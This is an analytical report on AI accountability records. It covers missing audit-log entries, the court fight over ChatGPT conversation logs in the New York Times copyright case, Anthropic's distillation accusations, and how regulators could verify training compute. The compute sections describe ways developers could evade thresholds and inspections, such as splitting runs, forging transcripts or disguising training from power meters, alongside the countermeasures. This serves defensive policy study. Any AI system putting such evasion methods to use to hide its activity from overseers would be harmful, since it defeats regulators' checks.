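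Recovering the lost entries was harder. The fault affected 18 types of event. OpenAI could reconstruct some of them from other databases, but for six types it could recover only the latest change to each item. It had stored details about who made the changes, such as their session and internet address, only in the lost entries, so it could not recover them. If a thief had used an administrator's account to create a key in December, the customer could learn that the key existed but could not tell from this log who had created it.

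These were records of account changes, not the logs of a high-risk AI system, and nothing suggests that OpenAI lost them on purpose. But the same fault could occur in a hiring program, and a hash chain wouldn't have helped, because the entries that did arrive would have formed an unbroken chain.

Numbering the events is a partial remedy. Each service gives every event the next number before sending it, so if the log receives 1, 2, 3 and 5, it is missing event 4. The service has to assign the numbers because, if the log assigned them on arrival, it would give the fifth event number 4 and leave no gap.

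Numbering the events wouldn't have been enough to expose OpenAI's fault quickly, because the new service sent nothing. The log might have received event 4,117 from the old service and then nothing more, which would have looked the same as a service with nothing to report. Each service therefore also needs to send a regular count, such as "260 events today", through a separate channel. A count that doesn't match the log, or doesn't arrive, should raise an alarm.

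An alert on falling log volume is a useful backup, but it has to track each type of event separately. Suppose a log normally receives 10,000 entries a day, 300 of which record new access keys. If those 300 go missing, the total falls by 3%, which could easily be ordinary variation, but the count of new-key entries falls to zero, which is obviously wrong. OpenAI now monitors volume by event type and is adding the details of who made each change to a second database.

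Gaps in a log take longer to detect when the logged events are rare. If customers delete two projects a day on average, at random, the chance of a day with no deletions is e⁻², or about 14%, so an alarm after one day without any would often be false. The chance of a whole week with none is e⁻¹⁴, less than one in a million, so an alarm after a week would almost always be right. Official rules could require companies to base the waiting time on this kind of calculation and to tell the authority about any gap they find. The AI Act does not specifically require reporting a gap in a log.

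OpenAI's customers could notice the missing entries because they knew what they had done in their own accounts and could check the log. Job applicants know they applied but can't see the employer's log, so they can't tell whether entries are missing.

### Privacy and cost

Storing text is cheap. If a hiring program handles a million applications and records 20 kilobytes about each, the log takes up 20 gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a plausible price for cloud storage, storing the log costs 40 cents a month. Adding a 32-byte hash to each entry increases the size by less than 0.2%.

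Video is much more expensive to store. A hundred cameras that each record two megabits per second would produce about 390,000 gigabytes in six months, which would cost nearly $8,000 a month at the same price. The minimum rules for biometric systems avoid most of this expense because they require only the input that led to a match. This also keeps the faces of everyone else who walked past the camera out of the log. But without those faces, officials can't use the log to find out whether the system failed to recognise people it should have matched.

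The larger costs come from designing the log, securing it and reading it. A log of a million CVs would attract thieves, and employers can use a log that names the reviewers of each decision to monitor them. Compliance costs were among the EU's reasons for delaying the high-risk rules. These costs are a fair reason to keep entries short and strictly limit access, but a weak reason to leave out a standard list of contents, because a company that has to guess what the law requires may well record more than it needs.

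Hash trees could ease the conflict between privacy and proof. In the earlier example, the employer could have sent the woman a copy of her log entry when it rejected her in January. Once it had lodged that day's root with the regulator, it could also have sent her the 640 bytes that prove the entry was in the log. It could then have deleted her data in July, and she could still have proved in September which score the log contained, as long as the regulator had kept the root. Other rejected applicants could have done the same, and by comparing entries they might have found out whether the program treated mothers differently.

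## ChatGPT conversation logs and account records as evidence

The EU's logging rules cover only high-risk systems, so they don't apply to most chatbot conversations. But a court can order a company to keep conversations and hand them over, and judges have done both in the copyright case that newspapers and authors brought against OpenAI. AI companies also use their own records as evidence against customers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying its models' abilities, but outsiders can't check its evidence.

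### What the logs could prove

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Other publishers and authors brought similar suits, which a New York court now handles together. The newspapers argue that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces them for users. OpenAI replies that training on published text is "fair use", an exception to copyright, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026).

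The Times attached examples of copied articles to its complaint. These examples show that ChatGPT can reproduce an article, but not that ordinary users ever get it to do so. OpenAI has claimed that the publishers "hacked" ChatGPT to fabricate evidence, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Millions of ChatGPT Logs in Copyright Battle*. In March 2026, OpenAI asked for the prompts behind the examples, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). If the Times needed hundreds of contrived attempts to get one copied article, the examples are weak evidence about normal use.

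Conversation logs avoid this objection because ordinary users wrote the prompts for their own purposes. They also record how older versions behaved. OpenAI has since added a filter that blocks ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, so testing it today would not reveal how often it did so in early 2023. That frequency matters for damages and for whether ChatGPT takes readers away from newspapers. The logs could also help OpenAI, whose fair use defence is stronger if nearly everyone uses ChatGPT for things like recipes and computer code.

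### The order to keep deleted conversations

OpenAI stores most ChatGPT conversations. It keeps those that users delete or hold in a temporary mode for only about 30 days, according to a court filing by News Plaintiffs (2026), a group made up of the Times and other publishers suing OpenAI. In January 2025, the publishers asked the court to order OpenAI to keep all conversations. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside the deleted conversations or anonymize them.

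By May 2025, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would voluntarily preserve output logs that were due to be deleted. On 13 May, *Order* (Wang, 2025) directed it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

The next day, OpenAI (2025) objected in a letter to the court that the order would make it disregard its commitments to hundreds of millions of people, as well as to businesses and governments. It also argued that the deleted conversations would add little to the tens of billions it had kept. Wang's second *Order* (2025) responds with a hypothetical example of someone who uses ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the evidence. If such people delete more than others, the remaining conversations will understate the copying.

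Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the case, left the order in place in June. Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete conversations because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show that many users would do so. People also delete conversations about their health, marriages and employers, and most of them have probably never heard of the case.

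Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reported that Wang had said in May that the order was "not forever". The two sides later agreed to end it, and the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) released OpenAI from the duty as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the conversations it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue saving conversations from accounts linked to websites that the publishers had named. OpenAI may therefore still have a chat that a person in Ohio deleted in July 2025, but should not have one deleted by a person in Paris.

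### How a sample supports a claim about the whole

OpenAI compresses older conversations, which must be decompressed before anyone can search their text. The publishers and OpenAI therefore agreed to use a sample. The publishers proposed 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million.

If one conversation in 10,000 reproduces protected text, a random sample of 20 million should contain about 2,000 that do. For rare events, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about twice the square root of the count, which here is about 88 conversations. If the sample contains 2,000 such conversations and OpenAI has 20 billion conversations in total (an invented figure), the 95% confidence range for the total that reproduce protected text is 1.91 million to 2.09 million.

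The publishers' own estimates of the rate were lower. A filing by OpenAI (2025) cites them as between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations.

| Share that reproduces protected text | Sample | Expected count | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 million | 2,000 | 4% |
| 6 in 100,000 | 20 million | 1,200 | 6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 million | 200 | 14% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 120 million | 1,200 | 6% |

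A margin of 14% is enough to show that copying happened regularly. But if five of the publishers divide 200 copied conversations equally, each has only 40, which raises the margin to about 31%.

These margins cover only random sampling error. Suppose users deleted 10% of all conversations, and the deleted ones reproduced articles ten times as often as the others. If a sample of the surviving conversations showed a rate of 1 in 10,000, the true rate across all conversations would be 1.9 in 10,000. A larger sample of the surviving conversations would narrow the margin but would not correct this error.

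Someone also has to decide what counts as reproduction. A program that looks for matching runs of words will miss a close paraphrase. It will also flag conversations in which a user pasted in an article and asked for a summary, even though ChatGPT wasn't the source of the text.

### The order to hand over 20 million conversations

In October 2025 the publishers asked for the entire sample. OpenAI wanted to search it for matching text and hand over only the relevant conversations. For the rest, it offered labels describing what people used ChatGPT for.

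OpenAI had a good argument about privacy. Its software removed names, contact details and account numbers, but it wasn't designed to remove medical details or confidential business plans, which can also identify people. After AOL released the supposedly anonymous searches of 650,000 users in 2006, Times reporters identified one of the users.

Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations in November 2025 and refused to reconsider in December. She found the other conversations relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), she thought users were sufficiently protected by the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the data. The publishers also had a practical reason to want all the conversations, since OpenAI's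 proposal would have made them depend on searches run in cooperation with the company they were suing.

Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretaps, but Stein considered the privacy interest weaker here because users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI. He found Wang's rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. That test is lenient, so upholding the orders doesn't mean Stein would have decided the same way himself.

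OpenAI had delivered the sample in December with more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable". A version with fewer redactions followed on 22 January, a week before the period for gathering facts ended.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of conversations, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. The conversations date from before OpenAI introduced its filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Wang also found that the company's witness hadn't been properly prepared and that its lawyers' objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026).

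The publishers asked the court to penalize OpenAI in July. They allege that it kept deleting conversations after the May 2025 order and replaced about 10% of those chosen for the sample, partly because the originals were gone. They also allege that OpenAI told the court it couldn't search its logs for their articles when it had already built tools to do so. OpenAI answered in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reported that OpenAI called the disputed conduct routine for a heavily contested lawsuit. The copyright suits were still pending in November.

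### The duty to preserve evidence

In American courts, a company must keep evidence once it knows, or should know, that the evidence may matter in a lawsuit, even if no one has sued yet. The company must then suspend its routine deletion, which lawyers call a litigation hold. The publishers argue that OpenAI's duty began no later than when the Times sued, more than 16 months before the May 2025 order. Because Wang refused in January 2025 to order wholesale preservation, OpenAI has a reasonable defence for part of that time. Its defence is much weaker for conversations it deleted after the order.

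Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a party loses electronic evidence and the loss harms the other side, a judge can order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". If the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to presume that it was unfavourable to that party, or decide the case against that party. Another part of Rule 37 covers disobeying a court order and doesn't require proof of that intent. The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to treat it as established that ChatGPT's logs show "substantial and systematic" copying.

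A presumption of this kind treats the missing record as unfavourable, but it needs backing from fines or from criminal charges such as obstruction of justice, because it only restores the loss that the company was trying to avoid. Suppose a company would lose $500 million if its logs survived and $100 million if they didn't. If there is a 25% chance that a court finds intent and imposes the full loss, the company loses $200 million on average by deleting the logs, which is $300 million less than if it had kept them.

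A standing duty to keep records works differently.

| | Duty to preserve evidence | Standing duty to keep records |
|---|---|---|
| When it begins | When the company should expect a lawsuit | When the company starts the activity that the law covers |
| What the company must keep | Whatever is relevant to the dispute | Whatever the law lists |
| Who can usually read it | The parties to the lawsuit | The regulator |
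| What a missing record proves | Nothing, unless the company should have foreseen the lawsuit | A violation |

A company that routinely deletes its logs after 30 days, before it has any reason to expect a lawsuit, doesn't violate any duty to preserve evidence. The Times could sue because it could test ChatGPT from outside. People who can't run such a test, like the rejected job applicant in the earlier example, may learn of the harm only after the company has deleted the logs.

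The preservation duty has a privacy advantage because it normally affects only data relevant to an actual dispute. A law that made OpenAI keep every conversation for five years would help some future plaintiffs, but it would also create a huge archive of people's private information. A standing duty to keep chatbot records would be easier to defend if it covered dates, model versions and safety alerts instead of full conversations.

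### Services that keep nothing

Some business customers buy access to models under "zero data retention", which means the provider doesn't store prompts or answers after processing a request. OpenAI said in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that the preservation order didn't affect API customers with these agreements or ChatGPT Enterprise customers.

Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want a provider not to store their conversations. But if a customer's software then reproduces newspaper articles or helps a criminal plan an attack, the provider has no text to give a court. The customer may have its own copy, though a customer that has done something wrong has a reason not to keep one. A duty to preserve evidence doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't normally require a company to create records it never had.

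A provider that discards conversations could still record the time, account, model version and length of each request, none of which reveals what the customer wrote. It could also check each answer for copyrighted text before discarding it, and keep a count of the matches. In the copyright case, the publishers similarly asked that OpenAI search each month's conversations for their articles before deleting them. A count would show how often ChatGPT copied, but nobody could check its accuracy once the answers were deleted.

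### Anthropic's case against its customers

The publishers did not need to know who was using ChatGPT. A company that wants to prove a customer's misconduct has to identify the customer, and its account records may be more useful for that than the conversations.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic used such records to accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It is common and not itself illegal, but Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models, and the company doesn't sell access to Claude in China, where the three companies are based.

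| Company | Exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it | Evidence that Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and request data that it traced to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Request data, shared infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

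The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which is normal for a programmer who uses Claude all day, so a per-account limit would have missed many of them. Anthropic had to find links between accounts, such as a shared payment method or bursts of similar questions at the same time.

This evidence links accounts to each other more reliably than it identifies who was behind them. Anthropic wrote that the developers reached Claude through resellers, and that one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. Some of the exchanges Anthropic counted could therefore have come from unrelated users. Account records also can't prove that a developer trained a model on the answers, because the evidence for that is in the developer's training data.

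Anthropic holds the records, competes with the companies it accused and published only a summary. It said industry partners had seen the same behaviour in some cases, which supports its account, but outsiders can't check that either. OpenAI's opponents in the copyright case can demand its logs, question its witnesses under oath and ask a judge to penalize it for gaps in the logs. The companies Anthropic accused had no comparable way to test its evidence. Anthropic could let an independent examiner inspect a sample of the records under a confidentiality agreement, as OpenAI let outside researchers examine the Hugging Face break-in.

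On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies similarly accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The advisory supports Anthropic's account more strongly if the agencies had their own evidence than if they relied on what American developers gave them.

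Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. Distillation is a standard technique, but that doesn't answer the claim about fraudulent accounts. In the same report, an unnamed American official called the copying the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

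### Making providers check who their customers are

Anthropic could have attributed the accounts more easily if it had known who opened them. Banks must verify their customers' identities. Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes a similar duty for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule, which would have required American cloud providers to verify the identities of foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule was still a proposal in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the Biden administration's order that the reporting requirement was based on. He left in force a 2021 order from his first term that authorized the identity checks, so the department could still adopt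 them.

Even if the proposed rule had been made final, it might not have covered the accounts Anthropic described. It dealt with services on which customers can run software of their choice, whereas a customer who sends questions to Claude is using software Anthropic has already set up. A company selling only that kind of access could argue that the rule didn't apply. Some developers check identities voluntarily. OpenAI has asked organisations for an official identity document before they can use certain models through its API, and Anthropic responded to the copying by tightening its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups.

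Resellers are the main weakness of such checks. A provider can verify that a reseller's papers are genuine and still know nothing about its customers. The Commerce Department's proposal would have made foreign resellers verify their own customers, but a reseller that profits from hiding its customers is an unreliable record keeper. Providers could instead require a separate code for each final customer and audit a sample of the identities behind the codes. They could then at least notice when one customer accounts for a large part of a reseller's traffic.

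A large AI developer could also get around identity checks by using false or borrowed identities. At $20 each (an invented price), 24,000 of them would cost $480,000, which it could easily afford. The checks would still slow down the replacement of banned accounts, and a person who lends their name to an account might later become a witness. But they would also put honest users at risk, because a leaked log is far more dangerous to a dissident or a journalist's source if it includes a verified name.

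## Reporting and verifying the compute used in training

Several AI laws require a developer to notify the authorities or follow extra rules if the number of arithmetic operations used to train its model passes a threshold. But the developer calculates that number itself, and these laws give officials no independent measurement to compare it with.

### Why compute became a trigger

Lawmakers who want to regulate dangerous models have to identify them before they do harm. Training compute is easier to use for this than tests of a model's abilities, which come late and give results that depend on who runs them. Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will need before it starts, because they have to reserve the chips. Large runs cost millions of dollars, so a high compute threshold exempts students and small firms. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled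 Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that chips are also physical objects, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms.

Compute has also been a rough guide to a model's ability. O'Gara and colleagues report that the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over the last decade, and models improved along with it. But at fourfold growth a year, the largest run grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a fixed threshold that covers only the leading model when a law passes may cover many ordinary ones a few years later.

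### Three thresholds

| | US order of 2023 | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | 10^25 floating-point operations | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations |
| What it triggers | Reports to the federal government | Notification to the Commission and the duties for models with systemic risk | The rules for frontier developers |
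| When | During planning and training | Within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the model will pass it | When a developer starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold |
| Status | Revoked in January 2025 | In force since August 2025 | In force since January 2026 |

The US order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order's revocation left the Commerce Department's rule for cloud providers unfinished.

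Outsiders learn little from the EU notifications, because the Act doesn't require the Commission to publish them. The Commission does have to publish a list of models with systemic risk, though it may leave out trade secrets. If researchers estimate that a model was trained with far more than 10^25 FLOP and it isn't on the list, they have a good reason to ask why. But they can't use the list to detect a false compute figure, because it needn't include the figures developers reported.

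SB 53 doesn't require developers to notify California separately when a model crosses the compute threshold. If a developer reports nothing because it calculated a total of 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, the state can't tell whether the model really was smaller, the developer made an honest mistake, or it broke the law. New York City's audit law for hiring software has the same weakness. The EU can check more easily, because most providers of general-purpose models must document their training compute even if they are below the threshold, and the AI Office can request that documentation.

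The EU counts only floating-point operations, which handle numbers with a decimal point, while the American texts also count integer operations. If developers learned to train large models with integer operations, they could argue that much of the computation didn't count under the EU's rules.

### How a developer estimates its total

One method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the time. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% of their top speed for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

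10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25

The total is three times the EU threshold of 10^25 and less than a third of California's threshold of 10^26. The same chips would pass the EU threshold after 29 days and California's after 289 days.

The share of their top speed that chips reach is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that it can range from below 1% to around 90%. Using 50% instead of 40% raises the total to 3.9 × 10^25.

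The other method starts from the model. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. About two are for making a prediction and four for working out how to correct it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 13 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.3 × 10^13) ≈ 3.1 × 10^25

A developer can estimate training compute from records of the hardware or from the design of the model. An official who asks for both estimates can question the developer if the two figures differ widely.

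### How the figure goes wrong

Even an honest developer has to decide which operations to count. Storing every intermediate result takes a lot of memory, so training programs often discard some results and calculate them again later. Suppose a run needs 10^25 different operations, but the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25 because they repeat some of them. The model is exactly at the EU threshold if the repeated operations are excluded, and 50% above it if they are included. A rule has to specify whether to count repeated operations, or two developers with identical runs could report different totals.

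A dishonest developer could split a training run in two to stay under a compute threshold. It could train a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, save it, and then present another 6 × 10^24 FLOP of training on the saved model as a new run. Neither run reaches 10^25 FLOP, but together they total 1.2 × 10^25. The EU counts cumulative compute, and California includes later fine-tuning and other material changes, so leaving out the first run would break the rules. An official would still have to discover that the two runs were connected.

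Distillation is harder to classify. Suppose a small model takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train on a trillion tokens generated by a much larger one. If the larger model has a trillion parameters, generating that text takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU counts the compute used to generate training data, but the total is still only 7 × 10^24 FLOP, below its threshold of 10^25. The small model may still have acquired many of the larger one's abilities.

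A developer can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question, which adds nothing to total training compute. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected much of the danger to come from later training and from the use of existing models. They also expected better algorithms to keep reducing the compute needed to produce dangerous models.

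| Cause of a low figure | Evasion or technical change? |
|---|---|
| Reporting one run as several | Evasion |
| Leaving out later training | Evasion, if the law counts it |
| Leaving out repeated operations | Neither, until the rule says what to count |
| Distillation | Usually technical change, though a developer could choose it to stay below the threshold |
| More computation at the time of use | Technical change |
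| More efficient algorithms | Technical change |

Better records of training compute help only against evasion of the threshold. If a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP is dangerous but falls below the threshold, an accurate report will still leave it outside the rule. To cover it, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold or add a different test.

### Snapshots, transcripts and inspections

How could an official check the total without taking the developer's word for it? Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system that ties the reported figure to the chips. (Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind.) It works as follows:

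1. At random moments, about once every ten days on average, software built into each chip copies the part of the model's weights in its memory and records a hash of the copy where the developer can't alter it.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript, consisting of the training data in order, the settings and a series of intermediate versions of the model. It gives the inspectors hashes of the transcript, which commit it to one version.
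3. The inspectors choose chips at random from a directory of owners. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and collect its hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to identify the training run it came from. In a computing centre that both sides trust, the inspectors repeat a few short stretches of that run and check that each one leads from one saved version to roughly the next.
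5. If everything agrees, the inspectors can use the transcript to calculate the compute and check other rules, such as limits on the training data.

The snapshots have to come at random times because a developer that knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each one. To expose split runs, Shavit would make developers generate a model's first weights from a known formula and a short starting number, so that inspectors could check that a supposedly new model started from scratch.

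The fourth step is the least secure. Because of small hardware variations, two repetitions of the same training never match exactly, so inspectors have to tolerate some difference, which a forger can exploit. Researchers had already found ways to fake transcripts that passed earlier tests of this kind, and Shavit left the design of a reliable test as an open problem. The system also requires developers to keep transcripts of small runs, because an isolated fragment of weights doesn't reveal how large the run was.

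Another problem is that the same chips run weather simulations and other scientific work. Shavit knew of no simple way for a chip to detect whether it was training a model, so some chips would have to be exempt at first. A developer could then try to hide a training run on the exempt chips.

### How many chips inspectors have to check

Inspectors don't need to visit every chip. Suppose a share *f* of the chips took part in a forbidden run. A randomly chosen chip has a chance of 1 − *f* of being innocent. The chance that *n* random checks all find innocent chips is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one guilty chip is

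1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips took part, 299 checks give a 95% chance of detection, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 299 times is just under 0.05. The number hardly depends on how many chips the company owns, as long as it owns many more than the inspectors check. It depends heavily on the share that took part:

| Share of chips in the forbidden run | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
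| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A run on 1,000 chips is therefore much easier to find in a company with 10,000 chips than in one with a million.

The formula assumes that the inspectors know of every chip. If the developer ran the forbidden training on chips missing from the directory, the inspectors would find nothing, however many of the listed chips they checked. The formula also assumes that the developer can't influence which chips the inspectors choose, that every chip used in the forbidden training carries evidence of it, and that the inspectors recognise that evidence.

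Shavit's full formula allows for chips that hold no evidence. With one snapshot every ten days on average, a chip that trains for 30 days has a 95% chance of recording at least one. The share of chips with evidence in the example therefore falls from 1% to 0.95%, and the inspectors need 314 checks instead of 299. The formula also guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the legal limit. A snapshot from the first half of such a run does not prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped at the limit.

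Shavit calculated that about 770 checks a year on an owner of 100,000 chips would give a 90% chance of catching a training run of roughly 10^25 FLOP within a month. A run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP would require only 60 checks a year. Inspectors would need about 232,000 checks a year to catch a 10^25 FLOP run anywhere in a world with ten million faster chips. If each inspector made 1,000 checks a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

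That estimate is probably out of date. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly four million data centre chips in 2023, so the worldwide total has probably passed ten million. Large training runs are still the easiest to catch because they need so many chips.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting starts from the total capacity of a data centre rather than from individual chips. An inspector estimates how much work the chips could have done, subtracts the work the developer has declared and the inspector has verified, and checks whether the remainder is large enough for a forbidden training run.

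The 10,000 chips in the earlier example have a capacity of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP over 90 days. If the inspector has verified 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, only 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP is left, which is too little for a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP.

If the real work was a fifth less than declared, only 2.08 × 10^25, the remainder grows to 1.02 × 10^25, just enough for the hidden run. A developer might understate its training to stay below a threshold or exaggerate its permitted work to hide a run, so an inspector has to check for errors in both directions.

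The capacity is uncertain too. If the chips ran at 50% of their top speed instead of 40%, they could have done 3.9 × 10^25 operations, leaving 1.3 × 10^25 unexplained even if every declared figure was right. If inspectors assumed 50% to be safe, a developer that ran its chips at 40% and declared everything would appear to be hiding 0.8 × 10^25 operations. With 13,000 chips, the gap would exceed 10^25, and inspectors would suspect a training run that never happened. Baker and colleagues suggest using the best efficiency that developers achieve in practice, and helping less efficient companies to reach it.

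These errors matter more in larger data centres. With 100,000 chips, the capacity over 90 days is 3.1 × 10^26 operations, so a hidden run of 10^25 would use 3.2% of it. To rule out such a run, the inspector would have to account for about 97% of that capacity. A developer could also pause a run and resume it later. If 0.5 × 10^25 operations are unexplained in each of two quarters, together they are enough for a run of 10^25, so inspectors have to add up unexplained compute over time and across sites.

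Inspectors can estimate total compute from power use, since every operation takes energy and they can own the meter, but the estimate is imprecise because the energy per operation varies. Suppose a developer's declared work could legitimately use anywhere from 1,000 to 1,200 units of energy, and the developer does it with 1,000. It can then use the other 200 for hidden work without raising the meter reading above the expected range. If the hidden operations use a simpler number format, each one may also take less energy than a declared operation.

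Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this room for hiding on Nvidia's A100 chips as a share of what the chips could do at full speed in the declared number format. The table applies their results to the 10,000 chips, which could do 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days at full speed. The A100 is an older chip, so the last column is only a rough illustration.

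| What the inspector has | Hidden work that the meter can't exclude | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Power readings alone, worst case | 1.16 | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| Power readings alone, against one deliberate evasion schedule | At least 0.41 | At least 3.2 × 10^25 |
| Power readings, re-running of declared work and the tightest restrictions | 0.059 | 0.46 × 10^25 |

The first figure can exceed one because the chips can run twice as fast in the simpler format. Only the last row rules out a hidden run of 10^25, and even that assumes that the meter is perfect and the declared work took place. Power readings are therefore useful in compute accounting mainly when an inspector can also repeat some of the declared work.

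### Four ways to check the declared work

Researchers have proposed several sources of evidence that don't depend entirely on the developer's account. A chip could sign a record of its own work. A network tap could read the data passing between chips, and a sensor outside the chip could measure its power use. Inspectors could also re-run part of the declared training, as in Shavit's scheme.

| Method | Readiness | Risk to secrets | What could defeat it |
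|---|---|---|---|
| Signed chip measurements | Partial versions exist, but existing chips are probably not secure enough | Low if the chip reveals only whether it followed the rule | A stolen signing key, tampering or a flaw hidden in the chip's design |
| Network taps | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chip | High unless the analysis stays on site | Encryption, or traffic that the tap doesn't reach |
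| Outside power sensors | Researchers have tested them on single chips | Fairly low, though physical signals can reveal a model's design | Disguised work, cheaper number formats or unmetered power |
| Partial re-running | It needs a computing centre that both sides trust | High, because code, data and weights enter that centre | A forged transcript, or work that the developer never declared |

Signed measurements could verify training compute most precisely while revealing the least information. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a second processor that sits next to the AI chip inside a sealed case. It could certify that a model took less than a given number of FLOP to train without disclosing the actual number. If someone tried to open the case, a separate tamper-detection system would erase the secret key needed to sign such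 claims.

The hardware is hard to trust. Baker and colleagues note that researchers on small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading chip companies. Inspectors can't fix a flaw in the silicon with a software update, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Inspectors can add at least some versions of taps and sensors to existing data centres, which avoids part of this problem.

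Partial re-running and power sensors work best together. Re-running can show that a declared job took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. Power sensors can reveal that unexplained activity, though they provide little information about which model the chips were training.

Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler measure that limits the connections between groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128, for example, could exchange data freely with each other but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. They could still answer users' text questions but couldn't take part efficiently in a large training run, and inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. The measure would block training rather than record it. It would also hamper legitimate services that handle images or video, and new training methods that need less communication could get around it.

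### Tests on real chips and simulated data centres

In 2026 researchers began to report results for outside sensors. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their program distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and other work with 97% accuracy, even on models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the weights.

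They then tried to disguise training in four ways. The program detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time without having seen them before. The fourth mixed small updates to a few weights with long stretches of ordinary use, and the program detected it only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a test for the dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a developer that used them would need more chips or more time.

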